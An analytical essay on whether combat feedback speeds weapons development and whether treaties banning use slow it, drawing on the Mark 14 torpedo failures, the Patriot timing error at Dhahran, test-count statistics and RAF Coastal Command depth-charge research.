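# How combat use speeds up weapons development, and whether restricting use slows it

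## What combat feedback is, and the argument built on it

Combat feedback is information about how a weapon or tactic performs against a real enemy, provided it reaches people who can change that weapon or tactic. It is one common explanation of why weapons often change faster in war than in peace. If the explanation is right, it seems that banning a weapon's use should also slow its development, because its designers could no longer learn from combat. This matters for arms control because some well-known treaties forbid the use of a weapon but not its research, manufacture or stockpiling. If bans on use do slow development, such treaties restrain states more than their wording suggests. Otherwise, a state can obey one for decades and keep improving the weapon.

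### The stages of a weapon's life

Suppose a country with a long coast wants a missile that small crews on shore can fire at warships. In the research stage, scientists ask whether any sensor can tell a ship from the sea around it. Most of what they learn is physics, which holds whoever the enemy is. In development, engineers build prototypes and learn whether the parts work together, and at what weight and cost. In testing, crews fire the missile at old hulls on a range and learn how often it hits under conditions the testers chose. In fielding, factories build the missile in quantity, the army trains crews and fills its depots, and maintenance staff learn which parts corrode and which steps tired people get wrong. In the last stage, combat use, crews learn how well the missile works against people who are trying to make it fail. The target ships manoeuvre, jam and shoot back, and their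 captains may have studied the missile.

The stages overlap, since engineers develop a missile's next version while the current one is in service. American law nonetheless requires testing before large-scale fielding. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable when used by typical military users. Under a related provision, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has completed its first such test. The Pentagon's test director then reports on whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable in combat, according to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a handbook from the university that trains American weapons buyers.

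### Three things that look like combat feedback

*The Quick and the Dead*, a report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes combat feedback as a closed loop. Contact with the enemy and intelligence work produce data, which developers use to update tactics, software and equipment. Once checked, the changes reach the force before the enemy can react. If any of these steps fails, the feedback stops even though the fighting continues.

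When a missile crew discovers a better moment to fire, the discovery becomes combat feedback only once the crew tells someone who can change the training, the software or the missile. Often this does not happen. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More*, drawing on the work of John Nagl, describes how British troops in Malaya adjusted their methods against insurgents but the army did not absorb the changes into its doctrine or training. (Doctrine is the accepted account of how a force fights with the weapons it has, as taught in training and written into orders.) For the American forces, *Putting Innovation into Practice* (Lewis, Knoll and colleagues, 2020) reports only a weak tie between the lessons that studies identify and the changes that institutions make. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) also describes a lag in Western forces between recognising a problem and spreading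 its solution. Contact between soldiers and engineers can shorten the lag. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks describes some suppliers to Ukraine that send service teams to the front, and others, more interested in Western customers, that respond slowly to reports from the war.

Realistic testing is harder to tell apart from combat feedback, because good testers imitate battle as closely as they can. The main difference is that a tester controls the opposing team, which wants the test to be useful, while an enemy in war wants the weapon to fail and decides for itself how to defeat it. Writers who praise the front as a test site do not always separate the effect of a real enemy from the effect of shorter waits. CSIS's *Closing the Loop* contrasts American drone makers, who can wait months for their next slot on a range, with engineers in Ukrainian front-line workshops, who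 watch a drone perform and adjust it on the spot. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point concludes that continuous front-line testing beats long laboratory development. Part of that advantage may come from the enemy, but part comes from shorter waits, which a government could also achieve in peacetime by opening more ranges.

Combat feedback can also be confused with wartime money and urgency. In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian armed forces argues that war accelerates innovation by providing immediate feedback. But Zhuiko also credits the threat to Ukraine's survival, which cut through bureaucracy, and the supply of commercial technology. All of these were present in the same years, so the speed of change in Ukraine alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

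### Five kinds of progress

"Faster development" can mean at least five things, and a war may speed up some of them without touching the others.

| Kind of progress | What changes | In the coastal missile |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A weapon becomes possible that was not possible before | The first sensor that can pick out a ship at sea |
| Performance | The weapon does its job better or more cheaply | Longer range, better accuracy |
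| Reliability | The weapon works as designed more often and in more conditions | Fewer failures after a winter in a damp store |
| Doctrine | The force makes better use of a weapon it already has | Crews and scout aircraft learn to work together |
| Countermeasures | One side finds a device or tactic that defeats an enemy weapon, and the other side answers it | Ships carry decoys, and engineers revise the missile to ignore them |

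Militaries can take decades to work out how to use a new weapon. The tank entered service in 1916, but *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, an article on the Australian forces, points out that armies agreed on how best to use it only after decades of debate and experience. The aircraft carrier was similar. Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy*, which draws on work by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, dates its invention to the British ship HMS Furious in 1917, and the understanding of what carriers were for to planning between the wars.

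Doctrine can also change quickly while the equipment stays the same, so a count of new devices can miss nearly all the progress made. In August 1942 a Japanese squadron sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night action off Savo Island, in the Solomons. The American ships had radar, but their commanders were unsure how best to use it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the cruiser force spent the following weeks training for night fighting and learning to include radar reports in its commanders' picture of the battle, and about 90 days later it fought two much more even engagements.

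Economists who study learning in industry would expect experience to help some of the five kinds more than others. Nathan Rosenberg's *Learning by using* (1983) is mainly about minor improvements, which determine how much a major innovation eventually raises productivity. One of its examples is the jet engine, whose maintenance cost may fall to 30 per cent of its initial level after a decade in service. By analogy, combat use should improve the reliability of an existing missile more than it helps engineers invent the next weapon. This is a conjecture from civilian industry, and military history may not support it.

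### Adaptation, innovation and three kinds of restriction

Lewis and colleagues found no consensus inside or outside the Pentagon on what "innovation" means. In one influential usage, which *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF* traces to the historian Williamson Murray, "innovation" refers to change in peacetime and "adaptation" to change in war. That definition is awkward for a report on combat use because it rules out wartime innovation. It also fits the record badly, since the same article cites strategic targeting, which American airmen devised during the Second World War.

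Adaptation and innovation are better distinguished by the size of the change than by its date, since either can happen in war or in peace. Adaptation changes existing weapons or methods to fit present conditions. Innovation changes how a force fights in a way that alters its organisation, doctrine and main tasks, a definition close to the one in Stephen Rosen's theory of military innovation. New software that helps the coastal missile ignore decoys is an adaptation. Disbanding the country's gunboat squadrons and giving the coast to missile brigades with their own commanders and schools is an innovation.

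Restrictions on weapons apply at different stages. A use restriction bans employing a weapon in war but may still allow research, testing and possession. The model case is the *Geneva Protocol* (1925), which prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it did not limit the development, production or stockpiling of such weapons. The omission was deliberate. Five years earlier, the League of Nations' military advisers had considered poison gas and declared a ban on laboratory research out of the question. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is similar. It forbids its parties to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists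 (FAS) notes that parties may still develop and stockpile them.

A development restriction is a rule against designing or building a weapon, usually from some stage after laboratory research. Under the 1972 convention on germ weapons, quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, parties undertake never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" them, but this list does not include research.

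A testing restriction is a rule against trying a weapon out, for example by exploding or flying it. In the preamble to the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), governments recognised that ending nuclear explosions serves disarmament "by constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". This is the closest an official text comes to the argument about combat use. Governments reasoned that designers who cannot observe their weapon working will improve it more slowly. The argument about combat use applies the same reasoning to the battlefield, but a ban on use alone would still allow testing.

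### The argument in four premises

1. Battle yields information that laboratories and test ranges do not.
2. That information speeds improvement, beyond what wartime money and urgency do.
3. A state that does not use the weapon has no adequate substitute for the information.
4. A use restriction would in fact cut the information off.

Therefore, restricting the use of a weapon slows its development.

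The premises have to hold for the same kind of progress. If combat is irreplaceable for learning about countermeasures but invention goes ahead without it, the argument supports a conclusion only about countermeasures.

Premise 1 would be doubtful if a test range could have exposed the same faults at a bearable cost. A civilian study shows how one might check. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for assembling circuit boards. In the factories, users ran into 27 problems that merited repair and whose causes engineers had diagnosed. Of these, 22 had surprised both users and designers. In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed during design. Sometimes nobody had passed it on. One machine's camera, for example, failed on light yellow boards because the factory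 had happened to supply only green samples. In ten cases the designers had the information in the laboratory but did not use it.

The other seven problems came from changes made after the machines were installed. For example, engineers elsewhere in the plant thinned a plastic coating for their own reasons, and a laser gauge began to misread the boards. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast a designer studying nature, which stays the same while the designer works, with one whose product must operate among people solving their own problems. Like the engineers who thinned the coating, an enemy changes the conditions a machine works in, but the enemy wants the machine to fail. Premise 1 therefore has two versions. The modest version is that battle reveals what testers happened to miss, and better testing would weaken it. The stronger version is that battle reveals what no test could have included, because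 the enemy had not yet thought of it. Undermining this version would require showing that testers or intelligence officers regularly foresee what enemies will do.

Testing premise 2 requires comparing weapons with similar wartime budgets, only some of which were used in combat, and history seldom provides such cases. If the unused weapons improved just as fast, money and urgency would be enough to explain the improvement. Armies that fought for years and changed little would also count against the premise. Murray believes such armies are common, writing in IDA's *Military Adaptation in War* that most military organisations try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses. A weapon may also become cheaper or more dependable during a war solely because of changes in manufacturing rather than combat use. Von Hippel and Tyre cite an analysis of the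 B-17 bomber that tied learning on the production line chiefly to changes in the production process.

Premise 3 depends on the word "adequate", because substitutes for combat use do exist. Von Hippel and Tyre observe that a complete and accurate simulation would reveal every failure in the laboratory, but that anticipating failures can be complex and costly. Lewis and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of experiments, wargames and assessments. Clark and colleagues suggest that a force could make calibrated moves short of war and watch how its adversary responds. States can also study other countries' wars. The premise would fail if forces that had never fought with a weapon regularly kept pace with forces that had. The aircraft carrier is an early hint of this, since American naval officers worked out its role as a mobile airfield through exercises, wargames and argument. Yet only the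 war made clear how much the reach of carrier aircraft mattered against the guns of battleships.

Premise 4 is about how restrictions work in practice. A state at peace has no combat feedback to lose, so a ban removes information only where the state would otherwise have fought with the weapon. Even then, the rule may have gaps. Zanders describes the Geneva Protocol as a contract among its parties that allowed retaliation in kind and did not bind a party fighting a non-signatory, a colony or an insurgent group. A party could therefore have gained battle experience with gas without breaking the agreement. Information may also come from a permitted weapon that shares most of its parts with the forbidden one, or from a state that ignores the rule. If development did slow after a ban, that alone would not confirm the premise, because a ban can also make a weapon less legitimate and so deprive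 it of funding and of officers willing to risk their careers on it.

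## What battle reveals that tests miss

Soldiers use weapons in conditions nobody thought to test, which is one reason to believe premise 1, that battle yields information tests do not. They run a machine for days when its designers expected hours, or fire a weapon in a part of the world where its designers never worked.

Battle also reveals more than tests because the enemy tries to make the weapon fail. Testers can leave out enemy countermeasures even when their plan includes them. In fiscal year 2016 the US Army fired a Patriot air defence missile at a manoeuvring aircraft. The approved plan called for the aircraft to use electronic countermeasures, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported that the Army ran the test without them and postponed that part until 2020.

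War also allows far more trials than a test budget does. F. J. Milford, in a history for the Naval Submarine League, thinks the US Navy probably fired more live torpedoes at enemy ships in December 1941 than it had ever fired before for any purpose.

With more care, testers could reproduce the missing conditions, and with more money they could run more trials, but an enemy's inventions are much harder to anticipate. Two of the best-documented American cases, a torpedo and an air defence system, mostly support the modest version of premise 1, that battle reveals what testers happened to miss.

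### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. Its exploder could set off the warhead either when the torpedo struck a ship or when it sensed the ship's magnetic field while passing under the keel, where warships had no armour. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, had tested the Mark 14 extensively at Newport, Rhode Island.

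But each torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Bureau wanted its torpedoes back. For tests, crews replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. In fleet practice, they set torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging either. Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history office, states in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never tested production torpedoes against an actual target before the war. The tests it did conduct hid three serious faults.

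The first fault was that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it, so it often passed harmlessly under the target. One cause was weight, because the Bureau had enlarged the warhead without changing the exercise head to match. The other was a mistake about water pressure. The torpedo's depth gear calculated depth from the pressure near the tail, but water rushing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure there, so the gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down.

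Newport checked the torpedo's depth with a recorder inside the exercise head. According to the Naval Submarine League history, the recorder measured pressure, as the torpedo's depth control did, and the flow of water lowered the pressure at both by almost the same amount. The two instruments therefore agreed even though both were wrong. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the error, because it occurred only when the torpedo was moving.

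Newport had better evidence but discounted it. Testers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, where the hole showed the true depth. When the nets and the recorder disagreed, they trusted the recorder because nets hang crookedly in a current. In 1938, half the torpedoes fired by a group of destroyers practising off California failed. Many came up with mud on their heads, so they had plainly hit the bottom, 90 feet down. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own wartime history, the officer sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

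In the first months of the war, captains reported careful attacks that produced no hits. Newport tested the torpedo again in early 1942 and found that it ran only four feet too deep. That June Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the southwest Pacific, arranged his own test near Albany, Western Australia. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an article by a former commander of the US submarine force published by the Council of American Ambassadors, reports that the submarine Skipjack fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a net 850 yards away, and it cut a hole at 25 feet. By then Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, which Cox equates to a year's production. The Bureau objected to Lockwood's exercise heads, so he altered them and got the same result. On 1 August, after the head of the Navy had intervened, the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedo ran 10 feet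 too deep.

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded too early. This second fault was in the magnetic exploder, which responded to changes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. The exploder worked best where the field points steeply into the ground, as it does at Newport, and was much less dependable closer to the equator, where the field is flatter. A torpedo on a shallow setting could sense the ship too soon and explode as much as 50 feet short of the hull. The depth fault had hidden this problem because most torpedoes passed too far below the ship for anyone to notice it.

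The Bureau tested the magnetic exploder on a real hull in only one experiment before the war, sinking an old submarine in 1926. *Torpedoes* reports that the first shot sank it, while The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* counts two shots, one of which ran under the target without exploding. The Bureau kept the device so secret that the fleet received none until the summer of 1941. After many complaints, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines on 24 June 1943 to switch the exploder off.

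The torpedoes now depended on striking the target, and this exposed the third fault. Crews heard torpedoes hit a hull and fail to explode. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. The contact exploder had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 travelled at 46 knots, which almost doubled the forces in a square hit and could jam or bend the parts that guided the firing pin. A glancing hit was gentler and usually set off the torpedo, so a perfectly aimed shot was more likely to fail than a poor one.

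Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had crews fire torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and drop dummy warheads onto a steel plate from 90 feet. Seven of the first ten exploders failed, according to the Council of American Ambassadors article. A lighter firing pin fixed the problem. Submarines began to carry it at the end of September 1943, and by early 1944, two years into the war, the Mark 14 was reliable.

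### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

For much of this time the Bureau blamed the failures on captains who aimed badly or crews who prepared their torpedoes carelessly. The records from Newport were reassuring, and so were the reports from the fleet. *Torpedoes* cites one from mid-1943 in which the command at Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact failures and over 600 hits among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their shots and others with less than 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters, so it was reasonable to suspect that the captains accounted for the difference.

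The fleet's reports were too favourable, however. A premature explosion looks much like a hit through a periscope. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that captains believed they had sunk 211 ships in 1942, but Japanese records later confirmed 109. Cox adds that some captains switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes on each.

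*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a work from Montana State University, goes too far in arguing that the denial was inevitable. It draws on sociologists of science who study how institutions come to accept something as knowledge. Newport fits that account well, since it had held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923 and had little contact with outside engineers. But in the same years, according to the Naval Submarine League history, the Navy's own research laboratory shared its secret work on radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, also changed his mind. He rebuked both Newport and the Bureau, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until someone had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

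### Did it take a war to find the faults?

Years of peacetime service were no substitute for combat. The Mark 10, an older torpedo with a four-foot depth error, entered service in 1915, but the Bureau did not warn the fleet about the error until January 1942. Destroyers carried a different torpedo, the Mark 15, with the same magnetic exploder. Cox reports that its faults took longer to find because destroyers had fewer chances to fire it early in the war.

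Yet the Navy mainly learned from combat that something was wrong. Lockwood found out what it was through tests using a fishing net, a cliff, a steel plate and dummy warheads, all of which Newport could have obtained in 1935. The Mark 13, a torpedo dropped from aircraft, had a similar history. After it failed at the Battle of Midway, tests in 1942 and 1943 uncovered 12 major flaws. They also showed that the Navy's rule of dropping it at low height and speed, meant to protect the torpedo, made damage more likely and exposed the aircraft to enemy fire.

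The enemy did not cause any of the Mark 14's faults either. *Torpedoes* mentions that Japan may have treated its ships' magnetism to defeat the exploder, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The case therefore supports the modest version of premise 1. Japan's navy had fired live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and it began the war with the dependable Type 93. German torpedoes had nearly the same faults as American ones, so the omissions at Newport were not just a local peculiarity. When torpedoes are expensive, navies are tempted to test them without destroying them.

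### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and injured 98, according to Sağlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error*. A Patriot battery was guarding the air base there but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a timekeeping error that had been growing for 100 hours.

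When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be a moment later. The radar then examines only a small region, called the range gate, around the predicted position. If the computer has the time wrong, it puts the gate in the wrong place and the radar finds nothing there.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To convert the count into seconds it multiplied by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The digits run on for ever (0.000110011001100...), and the Patriot's computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, as the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* shows. The clock therefore lost that fraction of a second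 with every tenth it counted:

- One hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, and 36,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.0034 seconds.
- One hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds.

An error of a third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a Scud. GAO's figures for how far the error would move the range gate imply that the missile travels at about 2,000 metres per second.

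| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would lie outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for five times as long.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed that the Patriot's timing error should have cancelled out. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel found that programmers had revised the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles and had added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. This partial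 improvement made the system worse, because the computer now subtracted a slightly wrong time from a nearly correct one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

Nobody had noticed the fault earlier because of how the Army expected to use the Patriot. Its designers planned for a war in Europe, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would run for a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. After three hours the clock is off by about a hundredth of a second, and an aircraft at that speed travels only seven metres in that time. In the Gulf the batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for days and faced missiles flying about three times as fast. Together these changes made the error in distance roughly a hundred times larger.

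Combat revealed the fault before the disaster. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system loses its target at a shift of 50 per cent, and because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach that point after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, and they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for that long. They corrected the software and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how many hours were too long. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

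An ordinary test could have revealed this fault, as it could have revealed the torpedo's. Testers only needed to leave the machine on for several days, as the Army did in an endurance test after the war. But they could have varied many other conditions too, and they had no strong reason to choose this one until combat showed which untested conditions mattered.

The Scuds come closer to supporting the stronger version of premise 1. Iraqi engineers had doubled the Soviet missile's range by lengthening it and lightening its warhead. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) explains that the altered missile typically broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so the warhead arrived in front of a stream of debris, sometimes on a corkscrew path. The break-up was probably an unintended result of extending the range, but it still confused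 the defence. The Army and Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, rewrote parts of the software during the war to deal with it. American testers could have prepared for this only if they had known how the Iraqi design would behave in flight.

### How many tests would be enough?

Statisticians have a formula for the number of tests that a weapon must pass. If the weapon works with probability R each time, and one result does not affect the next, its chance of passing n tests in a row is Rⁿ. A weapon that works 90 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of passing one test, an 81 per cent chance of passing two, and slightly under a 10 per cent chance of passing 22.

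If a weapon does pass 22 tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 90 per cent confidence that its reliability is at least 90 per cent. A less reliable weapon would have had less than one chance in ten of getting that far. In general, to show reliability R with confidence C, testers need Rⁿ to be no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm and testers round the answer up. For 90 per cent confidence:

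- R = 0.90 gives n = (−2.303) / (−0.1054) = 21.9, so 22 tests.
- R = 0.99 gives n = (−2.303) / (−0.01005) = 229.1, so 230 tests.

Few programmes can afford hundreds of live test shots. For the Mark 14 torpedo, 230 shots would have cost $2.3 million and used up more than a quarter of a year's production at the rate of early 1942. Missile defence tests are even rarer. The Army carried out five Patriot flight-test engagements in 2017, and DOT&E reported that all five hit their targets. Taken alone, five successes show only that reliability is at least 63 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, although earlier flights and simulations add to the evidence. In the Gulf War, Patriot crews engaged about 44 Scuds within a few weeks.

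The same formula gives the number of shots needed for a 90 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once. Submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. Testers would have needed 22 live shots on the submariners' estimate and 114 on the Bureau's. The one or two shots in 1926 were far too few on either estimate. A very small test would have been enough for the contact exploder, because if seven in ten square hits fail, two shots have a 91 per cent chance of producing at least one dud.

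But the formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use, and at Newport they were not. Suppose that 1,000 exercise torpedoes in a row had run under their targets and floated back to the surface. The formula would put their reliability above 99.7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. The figure would be correct for exercise torpedoes and would say nothing about whether a warhead explodes, because an exercise torpedo has no warhead and does not touch the ship. The depth fault was present throughout those runs, and the recorder would have missed it every time. No number of exercise shots would have exposed the Mark 14. (Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem, distribution shift, when a model meets data unlike the data it learned from.)

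A bigger test budget reduces the uncertainty from having few trials, but it does not correct a test that leaves out the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Combat can help with both problems, at least for the war in which it takes place.

### Is combat evidence good enough to learn from?

One objection to premise 1 is that battle produces very poor evidence. Engineers on a test range control the conditions and measure the results, whereas people in a war are busy, frightened and often unable to see what happened. Years after the Gulf War, for example, experts still disagreed about whether Patriot missiles had destroyed many Scuds or almost none.

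In March 1991 the Army announced that the Patriot had succeeded in 96 per cent of its engagements. It lowered the figure to 69 per cent in May, and to 59 per cent in April 1992. The evidence for these figures was thin. American units had not used data recorders because commanders feared the devices might shut the system down. In Saudi Arabia one engineer made limited inspections of the sites of about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, often after the craters had been filled in. As Sullivan and colleagues describe, the Army treated a lack of evidence of damage on the ground as evidence of success, so a warhead that fell unnoticed in the desert could count as a kill. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud in only about 9 per cent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent.

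Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videos that television crews had shot from places such as hotel roofs (Lewis and Postol 1993). They looked for the frame in which a Patriot exploded and measured how far the fireball appeared to be from the Scud. They compared this gap with the distance the Scud moved between frames, which could be about 70 metres. If the gap was at least three times that distance, they called the shot a clear miss, because a Patriot can destroy a warhead only from within about 10 metres. In the clearest footage they counted 24 clear misses in 32 attempts. In the other eight the fireball covered the Scud, so they followed the falling object afterwards and, where the film allowed, looked for an explosion on the ground. With later footage they scored up to 29 engagements and found no convincing case of a destroyed warhead.

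Critics replied that news videos could not support such a conclusion. The experts GAO consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) said that the videos' 30 frames per second was too slow, since cameras at Patriot tests record 120 to 250. They added that one camera cannot show depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together.

Sullivan and colleagues, a group of physicists who reviewed the dispute for the American Physical Society, accepted that the videos could not give exact miss distances. But Lewis and Postol did not need them. A flat picture can make a gap look smaller than it is but never larger, so a very large gap on the screen means a large one in the sky. The physicists also compared the totals. A success rate of 59 per cent in 44 engagements means 26 successes and 18 failures, while Lewis and Postol had at least 26 failures on film. Even if the Patriot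 had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement, the two counts could not both be right.

The physicists did not remeasure the tapes, and one of them was not sure that the bright object in the videos was always the warhead. Still, Lewis and Postol's conclusion is much better supported than the Army's. It also agrees with what senior Israeli officials later said about their own wartime studies, which found at most one successful Patriot interception over Israel.

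The objection has some force, because a designer who trusted the Army's first figure would have concluded that the Patriot hardly needed improving. But rough evidence gathered under realistic conditions can still be more useful than precise measurements from an unrealistic test. Newport's recorder gave consistent readings that were wrong by about the same amount each time, so further runs would only have made the testers more confident. Lockwood's fishing net may have sagged or drifted by a foot or two, but that hardly matters when the hole is 15 feet too low. A news video cannot distinguish a miss of 10 metres from one of 50, but it can show a miss of several hundred. Rough evidence is good enough to reveal large faults, and a weapon may well have large faults in conditions that nobody has tested.

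This reply works less well when combat evidence errs in one direction. Submarine captains counted nearly twice as many sinkings as Japanese records confirmed, and the Army's scorers counted a kill when they found no crater. Both mistakes made the weapon look better than it was, and more combat would not have averaged them out. The corrections came from sources such as enemy records and television footage, which did not depend on the judgement of the people operating or selling the weapon. Sullivan and colleagues therefore advise against leaving a weapon's post-war assessment to its programme office and manufacturer alone. They also recommend sending technical staff into combat with complex weapons to collect data, because the operators will be too busy. Even a little data can help a lot. The Israeli recorders ran on only a few Patriot units, but they gave the Army two weeks' warning of the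 fault that disabled the battery at Dhahran.

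## How experience becomes better weapons and doctrine

For combat experience to improve a weapon, someone has to record what happened, including failures, and someone has to find the cause. A person with authority must then decide to change the weapon or the way crews use it. Factories or workshops have to produce the change, and crews have to learn it. The force must then record its results again, because the change may not have worked.

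Any of these steps can fail. The Mark 14 torpedo stayed faulty because the Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews for the misses that submarine captains reported. With the Patriot, engineers found the cause quickly, but there were failures in delivering the fix and telling users what to do until it arrived.

Historians can follow the whole process in the records of RAF Coastal Command, the part of the British air force that protected shipping in the Second World War. In June 1941 it formed a section for operational research, the statistical study of past operations to improve later ones. The physicist Patrick Blackett was the section's first head. The section averaged about 16 scientists and a few assistants, according to Timothy Walton's 2015 article in the International Journal of Naval History.

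### Depth charges in Coastal Command

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater, usually at a depth the crew or armourers have set in advance. In the first two years of the war, Coastal Command generally set its charges for 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University's online history of the section, planners worked out how much time a U-boat, a German submarine, had between seeing the aircraft and the explosion, and chose the depth it could reach in that time. A U-boat dived at about 2 feet a second, so with 50 seconds' warning it would be about 100 feet down.

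E. J. Williams, a physicist in the section, analysed every attack on a U-boat up to August 1941. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) gives his results. Only about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and 15 per cent had done some damage. Williams also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible when the charges fell, or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds.

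Experiments suggested that the standard 250-pound charge could sink a U-boat only from within 15 to 20 feet. If the range was 20 feet, a charge set for 100 feet was deadly between about 80 and 120 feet down, and one set for 25 feet was deadly between about 5 and 45. The table shows which U-boats each setting could reach if the charge fell directly over them. The assumed forward speed of a diving U-boat is 6 knots, or about 10 feet a second.

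| Time since the U-boat went under | Its depth (feet) | Distance it may have moved (feet) | Charge set for 100 feet | Charge set for 25 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still on the surface | 0 | 0 | Explodes too deep | Within reach |
| 15 seconds | 30 | 150 | Explodes too deep | Within reach |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 300 | Explodes too deep | Explodes too shallow |
| 50 seconds | 100 | 500 | Within reach | Explodes too shallow |

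(The shallow charge can reach a surfaced U-boat because the hull extends more than 5 feet below the waterline.)

The old setting suited a U-boat that had been under water for 50 seconds. By then it might be 500 feet from where the aircrew last saw it, in a direction they could only guess, and the charge had to explode within 20 feet of it. The aircrew knew the position of a surfaced U-boat much better, but their charges sank far below it before exploding. The planners had chosen the best depth for the average U-boat, which the aircrew had little chance of hitting. HistoryNet reports that the US Navy also worked from an average and set its aircraft's charges for 75 feet.

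Williams estimated that a U-boat partly visible or just submerged was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than 15 seconds. He was not predicting that a shallower depth-charge setting would multiply sinkings by ten.

How much the setting achieved is uncertain, partly because historians report different measures of success. Lancaster University's history reports that 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat in the second half of 1942, after the change to 25 feet. The Air Ministry history reports that in early 1943 the section used a success rate of 19 per cent as the baseline for a further improvement. These figures are so far apart for neighbouring months that they probably cover different sets of attacks. Walton counts only attacks on visible U-boats, and reports that their success rate rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent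 in 1944.

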